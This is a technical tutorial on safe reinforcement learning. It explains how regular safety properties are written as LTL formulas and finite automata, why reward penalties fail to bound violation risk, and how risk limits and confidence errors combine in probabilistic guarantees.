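# Requiring regular safety properties to hold with high probability in reinforcement learning

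## Agents, environments and the traces they leave

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Nothing in this procedure prevents the agent from causing damage while it earns a high total. Safe reinforcement learning is the research area that tries to guarantee the agent will avoid such damage, and one line of work in it deals with regular safety properties. These are requirements on a whole run of behaviour, such as "surface only when carrying a diver", that a machine with finitely many states can monitor. Most environments involve chance, so the probability of ever violating the requirement normally has to stay below a limit that the designer picks, say 1%.

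### The agent and its environment

Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a small maze game, MiniPacman, as their running example. At each step the agent observes where Pacman, the ghost and the food are, and picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or continue. The reward is +100 for collecting the food and −1 for any other step. The reward does not take the ghost into account; avoiding the ghost is a separate requirement. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the game ends or a step limit is reached. The agent's choices are close to random at first, but over many episodes it comes to favour the actions that led to food quickly.

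The usual mathematical model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and a transition function $P$, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For reinforcement learning one adds a reward function $R(s, a, s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so nobody needs the earlier history to predict what happens next. (Whether the agent has already broken a rule is another matter, and there the history can be essential.)

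The learner does not normally know $P$. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) spells out the standard assumption that the learner knows the states and actions and has a simulator. The learner can reset the simulator to the starting state or take a step in it with a chosen action. This "simulator" can be a computer program or the physical robot.

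A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps everything that has happened so far in the run to a probability for each available action. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic one puts all its probability on a single action. Memoryless policies are enough for maximising reward in an MDP, but Goodall and colleagues point out that they are not always enough for requirements about the order of events.

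The quantity that the agent maximises is the expected discounted return. If the rewards in a run are $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$, the discounted return is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Take MiniPacman with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an episode that ends at the food. Reaching the food on the fifth step gives a return of about 62, and reaching it on the tenth gives about 33.

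Once the policy is fixed, the only thing left to determine a run is chance, and the probability that a run begins in a particular way is a plain product. One multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the environment's probability for each resulting state:

$$\Pr_\pi(s_0 a_0 s_1 \ldots s_t) = \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_0 a_0 \ldots s_i)\, P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

In an example from Goodall and colleagues, the only first action leads to state $s_2$ with probability 0.7, the policy then picks action $a_4$ with probability 0.4, and that action leads back to $s_2$ with probability 0.5. A run begins this way with probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14. A single infinite run typically has probability zero, but the probabilities of all the finite beginnings uniquely determine the probability of events such as "the ghost catches Pacman at some point". Every violation probability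 is defined in this way, so it depends on both the policy and the environment.

### Labels and traces

A video game state contains far more information than any safety rule uses, so a labelling function labels each state with the set of basic facts (atoms) that hold there. MiniPacman needs two atoms, "ghost" (Pacman and the ghost are in the same place) and "food" (Pacman picks up the food). The sequence of labels along a run is called its trace.

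For a richer case, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers on a limited supply of oxygen that it can refill only at the surface. Their atoms are "surface", "diver", "out-of-oxygen" and "hit". One part of their requirement is that after the submarine has left the surface, it may be at the surface again only with a diver aboard. Here are two invented traces of six steps each:

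| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {surface} | {surface} |
| 1 | { } | { } |
| 2 | { } | { } |
| 3 | {diver} | { } |
| 4 | {diver} | { } |
| 5 | {surface, diver} | {surface} |

The first run is fine so far. The second breaks the rule at step 5, and nothing the submarine does later can repair that. Its six labels are therefore a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning after which the requirement is violated whatever follows. The label at step 5 is the same as the label at step 0, where it was harmless. It breaks the rule at step 5 because of the dive in between, so checking states one at a time would not find the violation.

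A practical advantage of placing requirements on traces rather than states is that the same rule applies to any environment with the same atoms, however large its state space. However, someone has to supply the labelling function. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes a method that avoids this burden by doing without one.

### Why a reward is not enough

An alternative is to penalize violations through the reward and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. This approach has several problems, some of which have good fixes.

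In a simplified version of a task in Goodall and colleagues, a robot on a grid must press a button and then stay out of a dangerous zone forever. Before the press, the robot may enter the zone. If the state records only the robot's position, a given step into the zone is the same triple $(s, a, s')$ before and after the press. The reward function takes only that triple as input, so it returns the same number both times. A designer can therefore penalise entering the zone always or never, but the rule forbids it only after the press.

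In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that this kind of failure also occurs in other tasks. Suppose an environment has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. A reward that makes both policies that do this optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat a single action are optimal too. Abel and colleagues also drew random tasks in environments with four states and three actions, 200 for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the tasks. Random sets of policies are not much like real safety rules, so the experiment does not show how often a practical requirement would fail in this way.

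If the state also records whether the robot has pressed the button, the two steps into the zone become different transitions and can have different rewards. A reward machine adds this kind of memory systematically. It is a small finite-state machine that reads the labels during the run and tracks the part of the history that matters. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that rewards that depend on history when defined over the environment's state alone become ordinary rewards over pairs of environment state and machine state. The history problem on its own is therefore not a decisive objection to rewards.

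Even with memory, a penalty only sets how much extra reward justifies a given risk, whereas the designer wanted to limit the total risk of a run. Suppose the penalty for being caught by the ghost is 1,000, and a shortcut past it gains 100 more than the detour. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. To lower that threshold to 1%, the designer would need a penalty of 10,000, and would have to change it again if the food became ten times as valuable. Even then, the 1% threshold applies to each shortcut separately. The agent would still take a shortcut with a 0.5% risk, and an episode with twenty of them has about a 9.5% chance of at least one violation.

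*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, in its setting, a sufficiently large penalty yields approximately safe behaviour, but it is hard to know how large the penalty must be. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties typically match the original constraint exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and in practice the weight often has to be large or specific to the problem. Large weights make the learning signal noisier and can leave the agent overly conservative.

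Discounting also lets a policy lower its discounted penalty by postponing violations, without preventing any. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 1,000 incurred 500 steps from now has a discounted value of less than 7.

Alur and colleagues formalised this weakness by proving that, without knowing the transition probabilities, one cannot in general write down a discounted reward such that every policy that maximises it also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement. Their proof is for requirements of the form "eventually reach the goal", and they note that it adapts easily to safety. In the proof, the agent has two options. The first leads straight to the goal, and the second leads to a waiting state. If the agent can never leave the waiting state, the first option must earn more discounted reward by some fixed margin. Suppose the probabilities then change slightly, so that the first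 option has a small chance of failing and the agent eventually gets from the waiting state to the goal, though only after a very long time. The second option now reaches the goal with certainty and the first does not. But the early steps, which determine nearly all of the discounted sum, have barely changed, so the first option still earns more. The result holds even if the reward can depend on the full history.

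In that theorem, the reward is chosen before the environment's probabilities. Some translations into discounted reward do preserve the best policies, but *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) notes that their parameters depend on the unknown transition probabilities. It works better to drop the discount and use the long-run average reward. If a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until a violation and 0 forever after, the average is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one, so the expected average is the probability of safety. Alur and colleagues prove that this translation is correct for safety requirements, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) extends the average-reward approach to a much wider class of requirements.

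Although a reward can make an agent maximise the probability of safety, an agent with no other goal may well spend the episode in a corner far from the ghost. A designer usually wants the agent to eat as much food as possible while keeping the risk acceptable. Adding the food and safety rewards together would again let the agent trade safety for food at a fixed rate. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore maximise the expected return subject to a separate limit on the violation probability.

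### Safe while learning, or only afterwards

A guarantee can cover only the finished policy, or it can also cover every run the agent produces while learning. An agent may violate the requirement thousands of times during training and still end up with a policy that never violates it. Such violations are likely when training relies on penalties, because the agent learns of a penalty by incurring it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) add in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, despite penalties, an agent may still choose an unsafe action even after it has stopped exploring and acts on the best of its current knowledge.

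Safety during training matters more on a physical robot than in a computer simulation. A simulated crash wastes some computing time, but on a robot even the first crash matters. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that while the dynamics are uncertain, every interaction is a kind of exploration and may end in catastrophe. A risk limit applies to a single run, so an agent that respects a 1% limit in each of 10,000 training episodes can still be expected to produce up to 100 violations.

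*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying the safety specification during both learning and execution. This definition is demanding because an agent cannot avoid a danger it has never met without outside information about it, and Alshiekh and colleagues accept that safe exploration needs such information. The guarantee in *RECREG* also depends on prior knowledge. It holds from the first episode when the transition probabilities are known in advance, but if the agent has to estimate them, it must first try every action in every state often enough for the guarantee to hold.

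### Where the approach comes from

Formal requirements were used to check systems before they were used in learning. In model checking, an algorithm decides whether the possible behaviours of a modelled system satisfy a formal requirement. Such requirements are commonly written in linear temporal logic, which dates from a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli and has operators for "always", "next" and "until". In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a finished system, a component that enforces a safety requirement while the system runs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to learning agents, placing the shield between agent and environment so that it replaces an action only when the action could endanger safety. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry, with a valve that has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield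 uses a cautious abstraction of the environment, without probabilities, and prevents every violation that is possible in the abstraction. Könighofer and colleagues observe that a delivery drone may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that fly erratically. A shield that tolerates no risk would then have no safe action to offer. Probabilistic shields instead compute the chance that an action leads to a violation and compare it with a threshold. The first ones needed the true transition probabilities, but more recent ones, including *RECREG*, can work with estimates that the agent gathers as it learns.

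## Writing a safety requirement as an automaton

No later label can repair a violation of a safety property, as in the second Seaquest run above. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all possible labels, and treat a requirement $P$ as the set of infinite traces over $\Sigma$ that satisfy it. A finite sequence of labels $u$ is a bad prefix for $P$ if the trace $uw$ is outside $P$ for every infinite continuation $w$. The requirement is a safety property if every infinite trace outside $P$ begins with a bad prefix.

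Every violating trace therefore has a first step at which the violation is certain. An episode that stops after finitely many steps violates the requirement if its labels form a bad prefix. A safety property need not involve harm. "Pacman never eats the food" is also a safety property, because a violation is certain as soon as one label contains "food".

### Building the automaton

A safety property is regular if a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can recognise its bad prefixes. A DFA has a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, a set $F \subseteq Q$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives exactly one next state $\delta(q, \sigma)$ for every state $q$ and label $\sigma$. It reads a trace one label at a time, changing state according to $\delta$, and accepts the labels read so far if its current state is in $F$. Goodall and colleagues build the DFA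 to accept exactly the bad prefixes, so an accepting state means that a violation has occurred.

Take the surfacing rule again. The automaton needs to distinguish two histories only if the difference can matter later. Before the first dive, the submarine may be at the surface with or without a diver, and afterwards only with one. To notice the first dive, the automaton must also separate a submarine that is at the surface from one that has not been there yet. With one more state for violations, that makes four:

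| Current state | Next label has "surface" and "diver" | Next label has "surface" only | Next label lacks "surface" |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start; not yet at the surface) | afloat | afloat | waiting |
| afloat (at the surface, no dive so far) | afloat | afloat | dived |
| dived (has left the surface at least once) | dived | **violated** | dived |
| violated (accepting) | violated | violated | violated |

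On the two traces from the previous section, the automaton moves as follows:

| Step | First run | State afterwards | Second run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {surface} | afloat | {surface} | afloat |
| 1 | { } | dived | { } | dived |
| 2 | { } | dived | { } | dived |
| 3 | {diver} | dived | { } | dived |
| 4 | {diver} | dived | { } | dived |
| 5 | {surface, diver} | dived | {surface} | **violated** |

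The automaton treats the two {surface} labels in the second run differently because it reads the first in "waiting" and the second in "dived".

The full requirement also forbids running out of oxygen and being hit. These clauses need no new states, only a transition from every state to "violated" on any label that contains "out-of-oxygen" or "hit".

Suppose the first run continues with {surface} because the diver gets off while the submarine is still at the surface. The automaton then moves to "violated", since the rule applies the whole time the submarine is at the surface, not only when it arrives. A designer who wants to let the diver get off there has to add a state.

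### Linear temporal logic

Writing such tables by hand soon becomes tedious, so designers usually write a formula and let a program build the automaton. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines the atoms with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds a few operators about time:

| Formula | True at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ is true at the next step | X surface |
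| G φ (always) | φ is true at this step and all later ones | G ¬hit |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at this step or some later one | F diver |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | ¬surface U diver |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. For example, a trace that begins {a}, {a}, {b} satisfies a U b, but one that begins {a}, { }, {b} does not, because a is false at step 1, before b becomes true. The rule about the button and the dangerous zone from the previous section becomes G(button → X G ¬zone), which means that whenever the robot presses the button, it must stay out of the zone from the next step on.

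LTL can also express requirements that are not safety properties, such as F food. Goodall and colleagues describe a simple way to avoid these, which is to use only X and G as temporal operators and to negate only atoms. Without the second restriction, F could still be expressed, since F φ is equivalent to ¬G¬φ. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2001), Kupferman and Vardi credit A. Prasad Sistla with the result that all formulas that meet both restrictions are safety formulas. Some safety formulas do not meet them, such as ¬F hit, which is equivalent to G ¬hit. Sistla also showed that deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take time exponential in the length of the formula.

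### From the formula to the automaton

One way to build the DFA is to make each state the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Consider the rule that a vehicle must brake one step after every alarm, φ = G(alarm → X brake). The initial state is φ, and a label without "alarm" leaves it unchanged. A label with "alarm" leads to the state brake ∧ φ. From there, a label without "brake" leads to false, which no continuation can satisfy. The label {brake} leads back to φ, and {brake, alarm} leads to brake ∧ φ again. Only these three formulas occur, so the DFA has three states. For longer formulas, the program has to merge states whose formulas are equivalent by propositional logic, or it might never stop generating new ones.

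Kupferman and Vardi prove in a different way that every LTL safety formula has a DFA for its bad prefixes. They start with the known result that any LTL formula has an equivalent nondeterministic automaton on infinite traces. Such an automaton may have several possible next states for the same label, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices is accepting. Each state of the DFA is the set of states that the nondeterministic automaton could be in after the labels read so far. When no state in that set has an accepting continuation, the labels form a bad prefix, and the DFA accepts. A nondeterministic automaton with $N$ states has at most $2^N$ such sets, so the DFA is finite.

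### Two requirements for Seaquest

Goodall and Belardinelli test their method on two Seaquest requirements. The first combines the surfacing rule with the oxygen and collision clauses:

$$\varphi_1 = G\big((\text{surface} \wedge X\neg\text{surface}) \rightarrow G(\text{surface} \rightarrow \text{diver})\big) \wedge G\neg\text{out-of-oxygen} \wedge G\neg\text{hit}$$

The condition "surface ∧ X¬surface" is true at the last step before a dive. From that step on, the submarine must have a diver whenever it is at the surface.

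Read literally, this is not quite the rule in the table above. The inner G already applies at the last step before the dive, when the submarine is still at the surface, so the submarine would need a diver aboard before it first dives. Both example traces would violate the formula at step 1. In words, Goodall and Belardinelli only require the submarine to have a diver when it surfaces. One more "next" repairs the formula:

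$$G\big((\text{surface} \wedge X\neg\text{surface}) \rightarrow X\,G(\text{surface} \rightarrow \text{diver})\big)$$

The repaired formula gives the four-state automaton. The printed formula gives five states, the number Goodall and Belardinelli report, because "afloat" splits into being at the surface with a diver, where diving is allowed, and being there without one, where diving is a violation. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to see in the formula, but a designer can catch many of them by running the automaton on a few short traces whose right answer is obvious.

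The second requirement is a deadline. Once a diver is aboard, the submarine must be at the surface within 30 steps:

$$\varphi_2 = G(\text{diver} \rightarrow F^{\leq 30}\,\text{surface})$$

The safety fragment does not allow F in general, but it does allow the bounded version. The formula $F^{\leq 30}$ surface is shorthand for surface ∨ X(surface ∨ X(surface ∨ …)) with 30 nested X's, so $\varphi_2$ belongs to the fragment. If the submarine has not surfaced by the deadline, the trace so far is a bad prefix.

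A DFA can't store a number in a variable, so it needs a separate state for each value of the countdown. When a diver comes aboard below the surface, the automaton goes from "idle" to "30 steps left". Each further step below the surface lowers the count by one, and a step at the surface returns the automaton to "idle". From "1 step left", another step below the surface leads to "violated". One countdown is enough because each later step with the diver still aboard sets a later deadline, and surfacing by the earliest deadline meets them all. The automaton has 30 countdown states plus "idle" and "violated", for a total of 32. Goodall and Belardinelli give 32 in the appendix but 31 in their main text, which is correct if "violated" is left out.

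A deadline of $k$ steps takes $k + 2$ states, which is manageable on its own, but combining separate deadlines roughly multiplies their state counts. Two independent 30-step deadlines need 31 × 31 + 1 = 962 states, and three need 29,792. The agent learns over pairs of environment state and automaton state, so a larger automaton usually means a larger learning problem.

A small change in wording can affect the automaton's size far more than the length of the deadline does. Suppose the submarine had to be at the surface *exactly* 30 steps after every step with a diver aboard, G(diver → X³⁰ surface). Meeting the earliest deadline would no longer satisfy the later ones, so the automaton would have to record which of the last 30 steps had a diver aboard. There are $2^{30}$ possibilities, more than a billion, even though the formula is about as long as $\varphi_2$.

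### How large the automaton can get

In the worst case, the automaton for the bad prefixes of a safety formula of length $n$ needs a number of states that is doubly exponential in $n$. Kupferman and Vardi prove an upper bound of $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ and a lower bound of $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}}$. The upper bound comes from the construction above, where translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton can increase the size exponentially, and forming sets of that automaton's states can increase it exponentially again.

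The lower bound uses a trace of $m$-bit codes, then a marker, then one more code, which must differ from all the earlier ones. A formula of length about $m^2$ can express this requirement. The automaton has to record which of the $2^m$ possible codes appeared before the marker, and there are $2^{2^m}$ possible sets of codes. With 5-bit codes, there are more than four billion such sets.

Some of this growth in size comes from requiring the automaton to report a violation at the first possible moment. Kupferman and Vardi also considered automata that may report late, as long as they eventually catch every violating infinite trace. *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* (2006), by Kupferman and Lampert, proves that a single exponential is enough for these. The probability of *ever* getting a report is the same with either kind of automaton, although an episode could end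 before a late report arrives. The smaller size is of limited use in reinforcement learning because these automata are nondeterministic. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that using one with an MDP requires additional actions to choose between the automaton's possible next states. Making the automaton deterministic can bring back the second exponential.

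In practice, the worst case seems to be rare. *DeepDFA* (2026), which works with LTL on finite traces, describes the resulting automata as often quite small despite the doubly exponential bound. Duret-Lutz and colleagues counted the "obligations" in collections of specifications. Obligations are Boolean combinations of safety properties and properties of the form "something good eventually happens". They made up 40 of 55 widely used specification patterns and at least 262 of 959 specifications from a competition for synthesis tools. Simple kinds of requirement are therefore common, but these counts don't separate out pure safety properties or measure the size of the automata.

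The transition function can be too large to list even if there are few states, because $\delta$ must have an entry for each label in each state. Four atoms give 16 labels, but 20 give more than a million. Duret-Lutz and colleagues store the transitions as decision diagrams, which test one atom at a time and share identical parts. They added their translation to Spot, a C++ library for LTL and automata that many other tools build on. Owl is another library for LTL and automata. The synthesis tools Strix and SemML, which construct whole controllers from LTL formulas, also contain fast translations into deterministic automata.

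*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) translates LTL into a logic in which a safety requirement takes the form "every finite beginning of the trace satisfies ψ", where ψ is a formula about finite traces. Tools can then work with DFAs throughout, and every DFA has a unique smallest equivalent that is easy to compute. The worst case remains doubly exponential. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) deals with formulas that can also refer to the past, which makes some rules easier to state, such as "whenever the submarine is at the surface, it has a diver aboard or has never dived".

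### Regular properties that LTL cannot express

Suppose a valve may open only at even-numbered steps, counting from 0. A DFA can monitor this rule with three states, "even", "odd" and "violated". It alternates between "even" and "odd", and moves to "violated" if it reads "open" in the state "odd". No LTL formula over the atom "open" expresses the same rule. Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that an LTL formula with $n$ occurrences of X has the same truth value on all traces in which the valve opens exactly once, at a step $k > n$. The rule allows such a trace if $k$ is even and forbids it if $k$ is odd.

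Regular safety properties are therefore a strictly larger class than LTL safety properties, and Goodall and Belardinelli state their guarantees for the larger class. The practical difference is modest, because a designer can either write the three-state automaton directly or add an atom "even" to the labels and use G(open → even).

### What no such automaton can express

"Eventually reach the goal" is a liveness property. An agent that hasn't reached the goal could still reach it later, so no finite trace is a bad prefix and the automaton could never detect a violation. The same is true of G(request → F answer), which requires that every request eventually gets an answer. A property with a deadline is often an acceptable substitute. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is a regular safety property, and its automaton needs about a hundred states. If episodes already have a step limit, that limit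 can serve as the deadline.

Properties that need unbounded counting fail for a different reason. Suppose a robot must never have delivered more parcels than it has collected. This is a safety property, since every violation happens at a definite step, but it is not regular. To see why, suppose a DFA with $n$ states recognises the violations. There are $n + 1$ histories consisting of 0, 1, 2, …, $n$ collections, so two of them, with $i$ and $j$ collections and $i < j$, must end in the same state. After $j$ deliveries are added to each, the first history is a violation and the second is not, but the DFA is in the same state for both and must be wrong about one of them. If the robot can carry at most five parcels, the property is regular, and seven states are enough.

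An automaton reads one trace at a time, so it cannot compare runs. Suppose a delivery robot's movements must not reveal whether a customer is at home. Two runs that differ only in whether the customer is there must look the same from the street. Each run may be acceptable on its own, so the violation can be detected only by comparing the two. Researchers call such requirements hyperproperties. "At most 1% of runs contain a hit" is also a statement about many runs. The automaton can only determine whether a particular run contains a hit, so the 1% limit on the probability of a violation must be set separately.

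## What "with high probability" means

Goodall and Belardinelli state the constrained learning problem as

$$\max_{\pi} V_\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_\pi(s_0 \models P_{\text{safe}}) \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for every initial state } s_0$$

$V_\pi$ is the expected discounted return of the policy $\pi$, and $\Pr_\pi(s_0 \models P_{\text{safe}})$ is the probability that a run from $s_0$ under $\pi$ never contains a bad prefix. The constraint caps the violation probability, which is 1 minus that probability, at the risk limit $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent should maximize its expected discounted return using only policies that violate the requirement in at most 1% of runs.

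Both chance in the environment and the policy's own random choices count towards this probability. Suppose a MiniPacman policy takes a shortcut past the ghost with probability 5% and a perfectly safe detour otherwise, and the ghost catches Pacman on 20% of the shortcuts. The violation probability is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. The policy just meets a 1% limit because the limit applies to the probability before the first step, even though the risk is 20% once the policy has chosen the shortcut.

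A single run is not enough to tell whether a policy respects the limit on the probability of violation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The agent is sent at random to one of two states, with equal probability, and in each state one of the available actions is certain to lead to a violation. If the limit is 50%, a policy may take the dangerous action in one of the two states but not in both. An observer who sees the agent take it in the first state would also need to know what the agent would have done in the second to tell whether the policy respects the limit.

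Goodall and Belardinelli's constraint must also hold for every initial state. Many formulations instead average over a distribution of starting states, including the one in Chen, Subramanian and Paternain's *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Suppose there are ten equally likely starting positions, nine of them harmless and one so close to the ghost that 10% of runs from it end in a violation. The average violation probability is 1%, which meets a 1% limit on the average. Goodall and Belardinelli's constraint fails with the same limit, because the probability from the tenth position is 10%.

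Finally, the requirement has to specify the length of a run. Goodall and Belardinelli define the probability over infinite runs, while Chen and colleagues only require the agent to stay safe up to a fixed step $T$. The same policy can have a violation probability of 1% over 500 steps and 100% over an unlimited run.

### Per step, per run or across many runs

A "1% limit" could apply to each step, each run or a whole series of runs. The table compares the three for a series of 1,000 independent runs of 1,000 steps each, assuming the agent takes all the risk it is allowed.

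| The 1% limit applies to | Chance of a violation in one run | Expected number of runs with a violation, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| each step, given no violation so far | 99.996% | almost 1,000 |
| each run | 1% | 10 |
| the whole series of runs | 0.001% | 0.01 |

The middle row shows the constraint above. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the chance of completing all 1,000 episodes without a violation is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. An operator who plans 1,000 missions and wants a 99% chance that none violates the requirement has to set $\epsilon$ to about 0.00001.

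The expected number of violations is 10 even if the runs are not independent, but the chance of having none can be very different. Suppose 1,000 robots use sensors from a single batch, 1% of batches are faulty, and a robot commits a violation exactly when its sensor is faulty. Each robot then has a 1% chance of a violation, but there is a 99% chance of no violations and a 1% chance of 1,000.

Small per-step risks add up quickly. At a constant risk of 0.001 per step, the chance of a violation is about 63% within 1,000 steps and 99.3% within 5,000. To keep that chance within a 0.01 limit over 1,000 steps, the constant risk can be at most about 0.00001 per step. In an unlimited run, any constant risk above zero makes a violation certain, so the risk has to fall toward zero to stay within the limit, for instance because the submarine eventually docks and stays there.

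A weaker kind of per-step limit restricts the expected cost at each step separately. It is one of seven common constraints compared in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of runs are in an unsafe state at any given step. If these are the same runs at every step, only 1% of runs ever violate the requirement, but if they are a different 1% each time, every run has been unsafe at some point after 100 steps. This type of limit therefore does little to limit the probability that a run violates the requirement.

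The distinction disappears only when the limit on the probability of a violation is zero. If that probability is zero at every step, it is also zero for a run and for any number of runs.

### The risk limit and the confidence error

For a given policy, environment and starting state, the violation probability is a fixed number. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate it from sampled episodes, and the estimate can be wrong. For example, if the true value is 1%, about 8% of 1,000-episode samples will contain 15 or more violations. Any conclusion drawn from samples therefore has its own probability of being wrong, called the confidence error $\delta$.

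A guarantee that rests on data needs both numbers. An example is "with confidence 95%, the violation probability is at most 1%", where $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big(\Pr_{\hat\pi}(\text{violation}) \le 0.01\Big) \ge 0.95$$

The inner probability is over future runs of the learned policy $\hat\pi$, and the outer one is over the data used to learn and check it. If many teams repeated the procedure, each with fresh data, about 95% or more of them would end up with a policy that respects the limit. The statement doesn't bound the violation probability of the other policies, which could be 2% or 80%.

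If a guarantee limits the risk of violation to 1% per run, but has a probability $\delta$ = 0.05 of being wrong, the chance that the next run violates the requirement can be as high as 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 5.95%. The guarantee therefore does not mean "99% safe". Most of the 5.95% comes from $\delta$, so a designer who needs the overall figure to be near 1% should choose a $\delta$ well below 1%. A 1% risk per run produces scattered violations, whereas a wrong conclusion about the policy affects every run until someone notices.

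More data can reduce $\delta$ for the same $\epsilon$, but it doesn't change the violation probability of a fixed policy. If the transition probabilities are known and the computation is exact, there is no $\delta$, but the risk limit still applies.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-level guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use samples to compute a set of plausible values for each transition probability that matters for safety. All the true values lie inside these sets with a chosen confidence, say 95%. The shield keeps the violation probability within the limit for every combination of values in the sets, so the limit holds in the real environment with the same 95% confidence.

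When a guarantee combines many separate checks, their confidence errors can add up. In the version of *RECREG* that uses estimated transition probabilities, the check at step $t$ has a confidence error $\delta_t$, and Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the overall limit holds with probability at least $1 - \sum_t \delta_t$. With $\delta_t = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 90%. If $\delta_t$ stays the same over infinitely many steps, the sum is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, so either the episodes must be finite or the errors must shrink over time.

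*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) has the same issue across training. It bounds how far the policies can exceed the constraint over $K$ updates. The chance of error it allows for this bound is $K$ times the chance it allows for one update, so 95% confidence over 1,000 updates requires a chance of error of only 0.00005 per update.

Some guarantees contain a third number, a tolerance on the limit. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2021) defines success as learning a policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible and whose expected cost exceeds its limit by at most $\epsilon$, and requires success with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, in which $\delta$ corresponds to "probably" and $\epsilon$ to "approximately". If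 the expected cost is the probability of a violation, with a limit of 1% and a tolerance of half a percentage point, a policy that violates the requirement in 1.5% of runs can still count as a success.

The letters do not have fixed meanings, as that example shows, and neither does the word "confidence". In *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025) call a state safe "with confidence" $\alpha$ if some policy starting there has probability at least $\alpha$ of staying within the constraints forever. They assume a known noise distribution, so the guarantee involves no sampling, and 95% confidence here means that up to 5% of runs may violate the constraints.

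| Work | Risk limit | Other symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Goodall and Belardinelli, *RECREG* | $\epsilon$ | $\delta$: confidence error |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, *Robust Shielding* | $p$ | $\delta$: the confidence itself, such as 0.95 |
| Chen and colleagues | $\delta$ | none for confidence in the constraint |
| Mestres and colleagues | $\delta$ | $\bar\delta$: confidence error for one update |
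| Omidi and colleagues | $1 - \alpha$ | $\alpha$: probability of staying safe |
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | none; $\bar C$ limits the expected cost | $\epsilon$: tolerance; $\delta$: confidence error |

### Limits on expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits an expected cost instead of a probability. A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost function $c$ to the usual model, and the agent maximises its return subject to

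$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs, which may be 1. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this constraint to its having the same form as the expected return. Methods for estimating and improving returns therefore carry over to costs.

A common objection to CMDPs is that they enforce safety "only in expectation". Chen and colleagues note that a policy may violate the requirement in every run, as long as the total violation stays below the limit. They consider this unsuitable for tasks such as driving, where even one collision is unacceptable.

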